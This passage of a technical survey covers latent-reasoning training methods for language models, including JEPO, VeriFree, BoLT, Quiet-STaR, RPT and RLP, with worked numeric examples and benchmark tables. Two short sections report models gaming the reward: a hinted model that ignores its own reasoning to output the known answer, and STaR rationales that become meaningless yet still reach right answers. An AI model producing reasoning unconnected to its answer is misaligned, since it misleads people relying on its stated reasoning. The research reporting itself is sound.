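STaR and TRICE need a program that checks whether an answer is right. This is easy for a numeric answer such as 408 but hard for a proof or a legal argument. Several methods from 2025 therefore insert the reference answer after each sampled rationale and use the probability the model assigns to that answer as the reward.

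*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed JEPO, which rewards each rationale with the log of the answer's probability given that rationale. The average reward is an evidence lower bound on the log of the answer's total probability, summed over rationales. Suppose the model gives 408 a probability of 0.9 after rationales A and B and 0.1 after C and D. The average of the logs is −1.20, while the log of the average is −0.69. JEPO can reduce this gap by averaging the probabilities over several rationales before taking the log.

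*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VeriFree, which uses the probability of the reference answer, rather than its logarithm, as the reward. If only one string counts as correct, the expected reward equals the one from a checker. The reward is also less noisy, because the method does not sample an answer. Without the logarithm, however, VeriFree still gives more weight to easy questions.

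Both methods also train the model to give the reference answer after the rationale it wrote. The table shows how the objectives weight the four rationales. The JEPO and VeriFree values use each reward minus the average of the other three, without later normalisation.

| Objective | A and B, each | C and D, each | Answering 408 after C or D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers, which STaR approximates | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |
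| Log of the sum, by rejection sampling | +0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| TRICE with control variate | +0.375 | −0.125 | 0 |
| VeriFree | +0.13 | −0.13 | +0.025 |
| JEPO, log of each probability | +0.37 | −0.37 | +0.25 |
| JEPO, log of the average | +0.31 | −0.24 | +0.05 |

The last column concerns a possible side effect. The basic version of JEPO trains the model to answer 408 just as strongly after C, whose working gives 398, as after A. The VeriFree researchers suggest that this could teach a model to ignore its own reasoning. Tang's group gave this part of the loss a weight of 0.01 or less on problems with short answers, so the effect there should be small.

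On MATH, a set of competition problems, the multi-sample version of JEPO scored about as well on new problems as reinforcement learning with a good checker. VeriFree raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 33.3% to 46.9% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Training with a separate model as the checker gave 47.0%.

The reference answer is only one way to phrase a correct answer, so a good rationale can still get a low reward. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) interprets VeriFree as replacing the false positives of model-based checkers with the false negatives of exact matching.

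### Using the answer to find a rationale

When a question is too hard, a model given only the question may never produce a useful rationale. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) therefore gives the model the answer when sampling rationales, as STaR does with its hints, and uses an evidence lower bound to keep the rationales close to what the model would write without the answer.

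Models that see the answer as a hint can misuse it. When Phan's group tried training one, it learned to reason as if it had no hint and then give the right answer, whatever the reasoning had shown. To discourage this, Zhou and colleagues trained their hinted model on rationales that the main model had written without hints, weighted by how often those rationales led to right answers. Removing the hint lowered their 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 55.7% to 48.2%. However, their method began with fine-tuning on long rationales from stronger models, so the training did not rely on answers alone.

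Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, had the opposite problem, because the hinted model tended to ignore the answer. Korman added a loss that makes rationales leading to right answers more likely than those leading to wrong ones. The experiments used a 0.6-billion-parameter model that GRPO had stopped improving. In the Countdown task, the model had to combine four numbers into an expression equal to a target. On problems it had solved at most a quarter of the time, one round of training on rationales from the hinted model raised accuracy from 8% to 19%. Further GRPO on new problems reached 23%, but had to generate new rationales at every step.

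The gains on GSM8K were smaller. Korman attributes this to the form of the answers, since a Countdown answer is a whole expression that reveals much of the solution, whereas a GSM8K answer is a single number.

### Native Reasoning Models

*Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends probability rewards to ordinary instruction data, without a checker or written rationales. Its main change is how it combines the probabilities of the answer's tokens. An earlier method, RLPR, averages them, which gives easy tokens as much influence as hard ones.

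Suppose the reference answer is "The answer is 408", which has four tokens. Without a rationale, the model gives each of the first three tokens a probability of 0.99 and 408 a probability of 0.2, for an average of 0.79. A good rationale raises the probability of 408 to 0.9 but makes the wording less predictable, so the probability of each of the other three tokens falls to 0.75. The average is still 0.79, so the rationale doesn't increase the reward. The most successful version of the new method weights each token by −log of its probability without a rationale. 408 then gets 98% of the weight, and the rationale raises the reward from 0.21 to 0.90.

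The method gives zero reward to any rationale that does no better than an empty one, then compares the rationales for each question with one another. Wang's group trained three base models on 200,000 question-answer pairs. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, including those from the group's own versions of the earlier methods.

| Method | Average of nine benchmarks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46.0 | 29.0 |
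| JEPO, log of each probability | 49.0 | 54.0 |
| VeriFree | 48.1 | 54.3 |
| RLPR | 50.8 | 65.0 |
| Native Reasoning, −log weights | 56.2 | 76.0 |

The improvement was mostly in reasoning. Scores on PopQA, which tests factual recall, and IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose by less than one point. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the average score rose only from 36.4 to 39.9, and all three earlier methods did worse than supervised fine-tuning. During training, RLPR's rationales became short and repetitive, while the new method's stayed long and varied.

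### Right answers from wrong rationales

None of these objectives checks the steps of a rationale. In the example, every method reinforces B as strongly as A, although both of B's products are wrong. Wrong reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer by luck when there are few possible answers. Suppose half of a model's rationales are sound and always reach the right answer, while the other half are nonsense followed by a random guess. Nonsense then makes up one third of the rationales that reach the right answer on yes-or-no questions, one sixth with five options, and about one thousandth with a thousand possible numbers. Phan and colleagues likewise found fewer right answers with wrong reasoning on GSM8K than on BIG-Bench Hard, which is mostly multiple-choice.

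Zelikman's group found that sampling more varied rationales made STaR worse, because more bad rationales reached the right answer by luck. In their arithmetic tasks, the written steps eventually became meaningless. Even with standard settings, some CommonsenseQA rationales only asserted that the chosen answer fitted the question.

A sound rationale may also differ from the author's. An author could have reached 408 from 340 + 68 or from 425 − 17, and we can't tell which from the answer alone, so the posterior in the gradient describes only how this model would have reached it. When Zelikman and colleagues compared STaR's GSM8K solutions with the human ones, the number of calculation steps matched only 53% to 57% of the time.

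This difference may not matter for accuracy. In GSM8K experiments by Phan's group, tuning on human-written solutions gave 58.6% accuracy, while TRICE, which tunes on the model's own solutions, gave 74.7%. The group suggests that when a model imitates human solutions, much of the training goes toward learning their style.

The difference matters more when the answers come from ordinary text, where some are wrong. If a writer guessed 398, the objective would reinforce C, which explains the number with a multiplication error, even though the writer did no multiplication.

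## Thoughts inferred for web text before training on it

STaR, TRICE and their successors require questions with known answers. Web text rarely comes in that form, but it also leaves out reasoning. Someone writing a statistics tutorial may tell readers to subtract the mean from their data without saying why, though the writer presumably knows the reason. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat web text as the compressed result of human thought. They suggest that people learn a lot from a research paper because they work out the missing steps as they read. In their method, a language model writes out the missing steps for each passage, and a second model trains on the passages together with these steps.

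Inferring thoughts for web text is meant to help models learn more from limited data. The computing power available for pretraining is growing much faster than the supply of human writing, so developers may soon run short of new text.

### One network for two distributions

In the generative model, a latent thought Z lies behind each passage X:

p(Z, X) = p(Z) p(X | Z)

Both factors also depend on the earlier text, which the formula leaves out. The researchers split each document at sentence boundaries into chunks averaging about eight sentences. Each chunk gets its own thought, so Z is a step-level latent. Z is also ordinary text, so an existing language model can write plausible values of it.

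The method needs two distributions. The joint model p(Z, X) produces a thought and then the passage that follows from it, and the inference model q(Z | X) produces a thought for a given passage. A single network can learn both because they differ only in token order. For each chunk, the thought goes before or after the text with equal probability, and a marker shows the order.

Suppose the text is "17 × 24 = 408", the chunk is "408", and the thought is "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68". If the thought comes before the chunk, the network learns to predict the thought from the question and then 408 from the thought. It learns to predict the thought from both the question and 408 if the thought comes after the chunk. Both orders use the usual next-token loss.

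### Thoughts from a stronger model

Ruan and colleagues first had GPT-4o-mini write the thoughts. They gave it a chunk of text and the text before it, and asked for the missing background knowledge and the reasoning behind each claim. They then continued the pretraining of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 480 million tokens of mathematical web text. Every method trained on 8 billion tokens in total, which allowed about 16 passes over the raw text, or about five with thoughts added.

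The table compares this method with several baselines and two ablations, each of which leaves out one part of the method. MMLU-STEM is the science and mathematics part of the MMLU exam.

| Training data | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% | 27.3% |
| 8 billion tokens of fresh raw text | 11.2% | 13.3% | 30.6% |
| Paraphrases in four styles | 11.1% | 12.4% | 31.4% |
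| Paraphrases with added reasoning | 19.4% | 21.1% | 34.5% |
| Text with latent thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% | 35.9% |
| Ablation: thoughts not paired with their passages | 22.4% | 20.2% | 33.3% |
| Ablation: no thought markers at test time | 20.3% | 23.0% | 31.8% |

Adding thoughts to 480 million tokens worked better than training on almost 17 times as much fresh text. GPT-4o-mini also wrote both sets of paraphrases, and the total amount of synthetic text was similar, so access to a stronger model does not explain the whole advantage.

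The first ablation used the same thoughts as training data but mixed them with unrelated passages. Ruan's group conclude that most of the benefit comes from pairing each thought with its text. The results support this on GSM8K, where pairing added 13 percentage points. On MATH, however, the model trained on unpaired thoughts already scored 22.4%, and pairing added only three points. Much of the gain on MATH seems to come from training on clear mathematical explanations, whether or not they are paired with their text.

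The second ablation changed only the test. Normally, the model writes its reasoning between the markers that enclosed thoughts in training. When it had to reason in ordinary text instead, it did about as well as the model trained on paraphrases with reasoning. The model had apparently learned to reason mainly where its training data contained reasoning.

### Weighting and resampling

If a stronger model always writes the thoughts, the method cannot help the strongest model. Ruan and colleagues therefore developed BoLT (Bootstrapping Latent Thoughts), a form of EM in which the model writes its own. Simply training a model on its own thoughts might not improve it, so BoLT chooses among several candidates:

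1. Sample K thoughts for a chunk from q(Z | X).
2. Give each thought the weight w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X).
3. Pick one of them at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
4. After doing this for every chunk, train on the text and the chosen thoughts, then start again with the new model.

The first three steps form the E step, and the last is the M step. The same network computes both the numerator and the denominator of the weight by scoring the thought in each of the two orders.

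The numbers below are invented, for K = 3 and the answer 408.

| Thought | p(Z) | p(X given Z) | p(Z, X) | q(Z given X) | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68" | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 75% |
| "The answer is 408" | 0.004 | 1.0 | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 5% |
| "The product is a little over 400" | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 20% |

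The second thought predicts the text perfectly, but the model would rarely produce it without having seen the answer. The third is easy to come up with but leaves the exact number uncertain. The first is reasonably easy to come up with and predicts the text reasonably well. Dividing by q corrects for how often the inference model proposes each thought. "The answer is 408" is easy to write once the answer is visible, so without this correction it would enter the training data too often.

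The weights also give a better bound on the log-probability of the text. The ordinary ELBO averages the logs of the weights, giving −2.55 here, while the importance-weighted bound takes the log of their average, giving −2.01. On average over samples, neither bound exceeds log p(X), and the importance-weighted bound gets tighter as K grows. With unlimited samples, the chosen thoughts would follow the exact posterior of the joint model.

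### Results over several rounds

BoLT still needs a warm start, because a standard language model has not learned to write thoughts in this format. Ruan's group first trained TinyLlama on 240 million tokens of text annotated with thoughts from GPT-4o-mini. The model then wrote four candidate thoughts for every chunk of a separate 1.92-billion-token collection. In each round, they restarted training from the original TinyLlama on the same text, so any improvement had to come from better thoughts.

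The bound on held-out text improved in each of four rounds. The probability of the text without any thoughts also improved each round, which suggests that the models themselves were getting better and not only that the bound was getting tighter. MATH accuracy rose for three rounds and then levelled off, but it kept rising into the fourth round when each model was first fine-tuned on MATH training problems. Later rounds sometimes corrected mistakes in earlier thoughts. In the first round, each doubling of the number of candidate thoughts per chunk, from one to eight, improved both the bound and MATH accuracy.

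In a more realistic version, each round used a new and often larger collection of text. Using the latest model to write the thoughts worked better than continuing to use an earlier one, and the advantage grew over time.

The BoLT models also did better than models trained on raw text for the same number of training tokens, but that comparison leaves out the compute used to generate the thoughts. The thoughts had about 2.4 tokens for every token of text, so generating four candidates for each chunk takes roughly 18 billion tokens per round, more than the 13 billion used for training. Ruan and colleagues point out that many separate, weaker computers can share the work of generating thoughts, whereas training needs tightly connected ones. This makes generation less expensive, but it still adds to the total compute.

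One score, accuracy on GSM8K with a few worked examples in the prompt, fell over successive rounds but stayed above that of the raw-text baselines. The decline disappeared after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The researchers suspect that heavy training on mathematical pages made the models worse at understanding everyday language, which matters for word problems. This is supported by the fact that the models that had trained most on mathematics usually predicted general web text less well. The decline would then be a side effect of the data rather than of the thoughts, but the experiment cannot rule out that a model's errors accumulate when it trains on its own output.

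### Larger models and ordinary web text

All of these experiments used a small model and mostly mathematical text. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler method at a larger scale in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*. They asked an open-weight model to imitate an expert thinking through a document, then appended the result to the document. They did not weight the generated thoughts or repeat the process over several rounds.

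They trained two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one on raw documents and one on documents with thoughts. The raw-text model trained on about three times as many documents.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw documents | 19.2% | 9.1% | 66.5% | 26.2% |
| Documents with thoughts | 50.1% | 21.8% | 75.0% | 46.7% |

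Thoughts also helped when documents were scarce. With 10 billion tokens of documents and a training budget of 40 billion tokens, the model trained on raw text went through every document four times, and its progress slowed or stopped. The model trained on documents with their inferred thoughts went through each document once and kept improving.

Wang and colleagues note that their model's average score approached that of Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on 150 times as many tokens. This comparison overstates the reduction in training data because it leaves out the data used to train Qwen3-8B, which wrote the thoughts. The training mix was still rich in mathematics, so the gains may be smaller for other kinds of text.

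Because the thoughts come after the document, they cannot help to predict it. In the terms that Ruan's group use, this data trains only q(Z | X). The prompt also asks for the thoughts of someone analysing the text, not of the person who wrote it. Like the persona reflections described earlier, these thoughts are a response to a document rather than an account of how it came about. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a method closer to that of Ruan's group, in which a teacher model inserts thoughts at suitable points inside each passage and leaves the original words unchanged.

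These benchmark scores don't measure whether thoughts help a model predict web text, which is what pretraining optimises. Kim, Kotha and colleagues measured this in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (March 2026). They trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of general web text, repeated as often as was useful, and tested them on new web text with no synthetic material.

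A megadoc is one long document built from a real one and several synthetic additions. In one version, Llama 3.1 8B wrote thoughts at up to 32 points in a document, each connecting the text before it to the text after it. In another, the researchers joined a document to 32 paraphrases of itself. They reported each result as data efficiency, which is how many times as much real text ordinary training would need to reach the same loss.

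| Synthetic data, 32 additions per document | Data efficiency | Gain on three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate paraphrases | 1.48 | 5% |
| Paraphrases joined to the document | 1.64 | 6% |
| Thoughts inserted in the document | 1.80 | 9% |

Training on thoughts therefore improved predictions of ordinary documents without them. According to Kim and colleagues, Ruan's group had not found this improvement on mathematical web text. However, half of the advantage over separate paraphrases came from joining paraphrases, which involves no inferred reasoning. Inserted thoughts also work partly by letting a model reuse scarce text for longer. Megadocs allowed about five times as many training steps before the model began to overfit. When the researchers fixed the training settings at the values best for separate paraphrases, megadocs still helped, but their advantage no longer grew with the number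 of additions.

### The role of the teacher

In each of these studies, an already capable model wrote some or all of the thoughts, so the student may simply have learned what the teacher knew. This is a serious objection to the first experiment by Ruan's group. It applies less to BoLT, where the later improvements came without further help from GPT-4o-mini, but the warm start had already given the model examples of good thoughts. None of these studies started from a model that had learned to infer thoughts from raw text alone.

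Kim's group give several reasons to think that teaching does not fully explain the benefit of synthetic data. When they made the student five times larger and kept the same teacher, synthetic data reduced the loss by more, even though a stronger student should have less to learn from the teacher. They also cite experiments in which models improved by training on their own paraphrases or thoughts. But they worry more about the teacher's influence with thoughts than with paraphrases.

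Wang's group found something similar when they replaced the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote the thoughts with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The student did better on most benchmarks, and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 11.7% to 17.7%. If the student were mainly copying the teacher's knowledge, the larger teacher should have helped more. The group suggests that the smaller model's thoughts may be easier to learn from.

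A model's thoughts about a collection of text can reduce the computation needed to learn from it, as visible steps do in the theory of hidden chains. The theoretical version of the objection is still correct that these thoughts add no information to the collection if the model learned everything it knows from it.

### Adding written solutions to pretraining

Developers can add new documents that already contain reasoning, rather than infer thoughts for existing ones. The latent variable is then visible in the new documents and hidden in the rest.

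Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens. For some of the models, questions with worked answers made up 20% of the data. After pretraining, the model with the largest and most varied set of these questions averaged 64.1% on a group of benchmarks, compared with 52.7% for the model with none. They then fine-tuned all the models on reasoning examples. Doubling the fine-tuning for the model without early reasoning data raised its average on a harder set of tests from 26.6% to 34.0%. With the normal amount, the models with early reasoning data scored from 37.3% to 51.0%. After reinforcement learning, the best model still led by almost 19 percentage points.

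Akter and colleagues found that doubling the amount of fine-tuning did not make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. They conclude that later training cannot make up for it, which is a broader claim than their test supports. The models with early reasoning data had seen about 200 billion tokens of it before fine-tuning began, and the test was not designed to match that amount.

Adding a small set of long, careful solutions to the large set did not change the average after pretraining, but raised it by about four percentage points after fine-tuning.

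More reasoning data is not always better, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, showed in November 2026. They asked how to divide a fixed budget between single facts and chains that combine facts. In their artificial world, every fact appeared on its own in the training data, but only some facts appeared in chains. The test chains included facts that the model had only ever seen alone. A mixture worked better than either kind of data by itself, and longer chains called for a larger share of single facts. For a simplified transformer and a large, balanced world, they derived the best weight on single facts:

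β = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), with z = L(1 − q)

Here L is the number of steps in a chain and q is the fraction of facts that never appear in chains. If half the facts are missing from the chains, the best weight is 0.50 for two steps and 0.62 for eight. The researchers' intuition is that long chains teach more about combining facts but use up more of the budget, leaving less for the facts outside them.

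They also trained a 150-million-parameter model on different mixtures of mathematical web text and worked solutions, then measured its loss on GSM8K solutions. The loss was 1.785 with web text alone, fell to a minimum of 1.608 with 20% worked solutions, and rose back to 1.768 at 50%. With worked solutions alone, it was 7.513. The solutions totaled only 277 million tokens, so training on them alone repeated each one about 36 times. The best share of worked solutions therefore depends partly on how many different solutions are available, and it rose when the researchers added more.

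In another test, worked solutions made up 20% of all tokens in every run but entered the data at different points in training. The loss was 1.744 when they were present from the start, 1.853 when they were added after 60% of training, and 2.411 when they were added after 80%. The runs differ in more than timing, because in the last one the final fifth of training consisted only of worked solutions, which is harmful in itself.

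### Text as a projection

Ruan's group added thoughts because they expected the resulting text to be easier to learn from. Yang, Xu and colleagues proved in *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (July 2026) that thoughts can also change what a network can represent. They describe observed text as a projection of longer sequences. In the simplest case, the longer sequence contains thoughts between special markers, and the projection deletes them.

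Many longer sequences project to the same text. The next-token distribution is again the posterior predictive, with the longer sequence as the latent variable. Each longer sequence's prediction also accounts for any new thought that may come before the next visible token.

Two theorems concern hidden Markov models (HMMs). The first shows that, under the standard conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, there is an HMM that no transformer of fixed size can approximate by predicting the observed tokens directly. The proof uses a process like the shell game, in which someone hides a ball under a cup and keeps swapping the cups. With enough swaps, tracking the ball takes more sequential steps than one forward pass allows.

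The second theorem shows that thoughts remove this obstacle. For every HMM, there is a simple projection that lets even a transformer without attention layers match the observed distribution, apart from rounding errors. The longer sequence records the hidden state next to each visible token. In the cup game, once the ball's position is recorded, the earlier swaps no longer matter.

The theorem shows that a suitable distribution over longer sequences exists, but not that a real model could learn such a record by training on the visible text. The construction in the proof may also need an impossibly large vocabulary, because it represents each state of the world separately. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a world with 100 locations, each in one of ten conditions, has 10^100 states. In practice, a model has to spread such a state over many tokens.

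The theory also implies that the benefit of thoughts disappears if the number of longer versions of a text grows only polynomially with its length. If the number grows exponentially, the sum over them has too many terms to compute directly, so BoLT uses sampling.

Later text can change the posterior over earlier thoughts. For example, the purpose of a line of code may become clear only when a later function uses it. In their experiments, Ruan's group gave the inference model the current chunk and the three before it, but no later text. They acknowledge a related limitation, that thoughts about one chunk at a time may miss the planning behind a novel or a research paper.

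### Whether the thoughts are the author's

Yang's group note that there is generally more than one way to extend a distribution over texts to a distribution over texts with thoughts. The thoughts are therefore not identifiable from the text, just as one cannot tell from the answer 408 how its author reached it.

BoLT's weights cannot show how often human authors used each of two thoughts that predict the text equally well. The relative posterior probabilities of such thoughts depend only on p(Z), which the model learned from GPT-4o-mini during the warm start. Suppose GPT-4o-mini explained 408 as 340 + 68 in 80% of its thoughts and as 425 − 17 in the rest, while human authors used each method half the time. With ideal inference, BoLT would keep choosing the first method 80% of the time, because the published answers fit both methods equally well. More rounds and samples would bring the thoughts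 closer to the model's posterior, which differs from the posterior for real writers.

The prompt calls for background knowledge and logical steps in concise, declarative language, so the inferred thoughts largely leave out the false starts, doubts and reasons for writing that are part of human thinking. If a prompt requires reasoning behind each claim, the model may also invent a derivation for a number that the writer only guessed.

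A proper test would need a record of what people were thinking as they wrote, perhaps from thinking aloud. Researchers could hide the record, infer thoughts from the finished text and compare the two. Web text usually has no such record, and Ruan's group describe the thoughts from GPT-4o-mini as a proxy for the human ones. An easier test would be to hide the steps of published solutions and infer those, but the steps are also a finished product, and the people who wrote them may have found the answer another way.

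For training a model to solve problems, it may not matter whether the inferred thoughts are the author's or the model's. In the first ablation, the model trained with unpaired thoughts scored twice as high on MATH as the one trained on fresh text, even though those thoughts explained nothing about the passages around them. The difference matters more when someone uses an inferred thought as evidence about the passage's author, because a model that has learned to supply a sound reason for every claim will tend to make authors look more careful than they were.

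## Thoughts rewarded for predicting the next token

The thoughts in BoLT's training data come from a model that is given the passage they explain. A model can instead write a thought from the earlier text alone and then predict what comes next. Comparing this prediction with the actual next token shows how useful the thought was, so the reward can be computed on any document without a teacher model or a list of answers.

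### Quiet-STaR

*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) extends STaR from questions with known answers to ordinary web text. It trains a model to write a short thought after every token of a document. Writing the thoughts one position at a time would be far too slow, so the method writes them in parallel. A single forward pass gives a next-token distribution at every position, which lets the method sample the first token of every thought at once, then the second token of every thought in another pass, and so on. Each thought is conditioned on its own earlier tokens and the document up to that point, but not on later text or other thoughts.

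A pretrained model has never seen thoughts in the middle of a text, so at first they make its predictions worse. Quiet-STaR therefore adds a mixing head, a small network that sets how much weight the prediction after the thought gets relative to the ordinary prediction. The reward for a thought z is

r = log p(next tokens | prefix, z) − log p̄(next tokens | prefix)

Here p is the mixed prediction, and p̄ is its average over several thoughts sampled at the same position. The reward covers several tokens because the exact next word often matters less than the content that follows. Training makes thoughts with positive rewards more likely. The researchers ignored negative rewards, which made training more stable but may have introduced some bias.

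Quiet-STaR continued pretraining Mistral 7B, a base model, on mathematical web pages. Without training on the test tasks, accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA. Longer thoughts gave larger gains. Training on more general web text raised the scores only to 8.1% and 42.6%.

Generating thoughts takes a lot of compute. A 1,000-token document with a single 16-token thought at each position needs 16,000 extra tokens, and the finished model has to generate a thought before every token it writes. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains the model in stages so that it no longer has to do this when writing, and the last stage uses reinforcement learning to return the model to ordinary next-token prediction without thoughts.

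### Right tokens and better probabilities

Two methods from 2025 use much longer thoughts but generate them only at selected positions. In Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT; Dong, Dong et al., 2025), the model reasons before predicting the next token. It receives a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 otherwise. A prediction may cover several tokens, but all of them must match.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward the gain in log-probability instead:

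r = log p_θ(x | prefix, z) − log p_φ(x | prefix)

Here x is the observed token, p_θ is the current model, and p_φ is a copy of the model that predicts x without a thought. After each training step, the copy's weights move 0.1% of the way towards the current model's.

Suppose a thought raises the probability of the observed token from 0.2 to 0.5. Under RPT, the reward is 1 in the half of attempts where the model predicts the right token and 0 in the rest. Under RLP, the reward is log 0.5 − log 0.2, or 0.92, every time. The table compares this thought with three others.

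| Probability without a thought | Probability with the thought | Average RPT reward | RLP reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.025 | +0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99 | +0.10 |

RLP gives the thoughts in the first and third rows the same reward because both multiply the probability by 2.5. RPT rarely rewards the thought in the third row. It makes eight attempts at each position and learns by comparing them with one another, so it learns nothing when all eight fail. At a probability of 0.025, that happens 82% of the time.

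The rewards also differ in that RPT favours the best single guess, while RLP favours matching the distribution of the text. In the first arithmetic example, 408 follows "17 × 24 =" in 73% of documents. RPT's average reward is 0.73 if the model always names 408, but only 0.54 if it names each number as often as the writers do. RLP's average reward is highest when the model gives 408 a probability of 0.73, as in ordinary pretraining.

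### RPT on competition mathematics

Dong's group started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, and trained it on 4,428 competition problems with their solutions. They used a smaller model to remove tokens that were easy to predict. Each of the 1,000 training steps covered 256 positions, and the model wrote about eight responses per position, or about two million in total, each up to 8,192 tokens long.

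The table shows how often the model predicted the next token correctly on held-out solutions. The three columns cover positions with increasing uncertainty about the next token.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, immediate prediction | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After RPT, reasoning first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

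Most of the rise in accuracy from 3% to 45% probably came from learning an unfamiliar task, since the starting model could already predict these tokens without reasoning. The gain over immediate prediction was three to four percentage points, enough to match a model with 32 billion parameters that predicted without writing any reasoning. Accuracy was still improving as training continued.

RPT also raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 68.9% to 71.1%. On 200 questions with checkable answers, it raised accuracy from 51.2% to 56.3%, and reinforcement learning on similar questions raised it further to 58.3%. As a control, ordinary next-token training on the same mathematical text reduced accuracy on the 200 questions to 10.7%. Comparing RPT with this control overstates RPT's benefit, because the ordinary training probably stopped the model from reasoning at length before answering.

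### RLP on base models

RLP rewards thoughts at one randomly chosen token per document, where the model writes 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each. Training directly changes only the probabilities of the thought tokens. There is no ordinary next-token loss, so the prediction after a thought can improve only because it uses the same weights that generate the thoughts.

In the main experiment, Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with RLP on a billion tokens of papers, textbooks and web pages. The table gives average scores on mathematics and science benchmarks.

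| Training | Before post-training | After identical post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| Ordinary pretraining on the same tokens | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| RLP | 36.0% | 42.5% |

The average score of a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model rose from 42.8% to 61.3% after RLP on only 250 million tokens. Its score on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, rose from 25.3%, about what random guessing would give, to 39.9%, but its score on AMC23, a mathematics competition, fell from 70.6% to 57.2%. After post-training, RLP's overall advantage shrank from 18.5 percentage points to 2.8. Much of the initial gain may therefore have come from teaching the base model to reason and answer in a usable form, which post-training also does.

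RLP depended on long thoughts. In a separate test with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it raised the average from 34.0% to 42.2%, but when the researchers limited the thoughts to 64 tokens, the average after RLP was 11.5%.

The slowly updated copy matters less than one might expect from the reward formula, because it supplies the same number for all 16 thoughts at a position. That number cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each thought's reward. As in Quiet-STaR, the update depends only on which thoughts predicted the token better than the others. If all 16 thoughts make the prediction worse, the least harmful one still becomes more likely. The researchers argue that this is correct because the shift raises the average reward. Changing how quickly the copy was updated moved the average score by less than one point, which could be noise.

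Hatamizadeh's group also compared RLP with their own runs of RPT on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. After training on the same competition problems, RLP scored 43.4% and RPT 41.7%. On a broader dataset with the same number of rewarded tokens, the scores were 42.9% and 35.7%. The group attribute RLP's advantage to its more detailed reward. However, when Dong's group gave wrong predictions partial credit in RPT, the results hardly changed. That partial credit did not measure how much a thought helped, so the result is compatible with the explanation from Hatamizadeh's group, but the cause of RLP's advantage remains uncertain.

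### A lower bound on the marginal

The thought is a step-level latent variable, and π(z | prefix) is the model's distribution over thoughts. Summing over thoughts gives the marginal probability of the observed token:

p(x | prefix) = Σ_z π(z | prefix) p(x | prefix, z)

RPT's average reward is this marginal probability. RLP works with logarithms, and by Jensen's inequality

average over z of log p(x | prefix, z) ≤ log p(x | prefix)

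Suppose the model writes two thoughts equally often, one giving the observed token a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.2. The average log-probability is −1.15, while the log of the marginal probability, 0.35, is −1.05. If the token's probability without a thought is 0.2, the average RLP reward is 0.46, whereas averaging the predictions over both thoughts would improve the log-probability by 0.56. RLP therefore maximises an evidence lower bound in which q(z) is the model's distribution over thoughts before it sees the token.

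The two sides are equal only if every thought leads to the same probability for the observed token. Suppose that before predicting the answer to 17 × 24, a model writes "this writer calculates" 70% of the time and "this writer guesses" otherwise, and then predicts accordingly. When the answer is 408, the average log-probability is lower than if the model had given 408 a probability of 0.73 directly, as in the earlier ELBO calculation. When the answer is any other number, its probability after the first thought is zero. RLP therefore penalises a model for settling an open question at random in its thoughts, even in the right proportions. The best thoughts cover the different possibilities and all lead to the same posterior predictive.

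A 0/1 reward can also be used to maximise the log of the marginal directly. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* using MaxRL, which divides the reward for each right answer by the share of attempts that were right. This largely removes the bias towards easy questions that comes from maximising the plain average reward. With eight attempts, a question the model gets right 20% of the time has 83% as much weight as one it always gets right. They tested MaxRL on reasoning puzzles, not on predicting the next tokens of web text.

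### Sentences instead of tokens

A good thought may predict the content of the next sentence but not its first word. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore have the model predict a whole sentence instead of a single token. Another language model gives a reward of 1 if the prediction has the same meaning as the start of the real continuation, and 0 otherwise.

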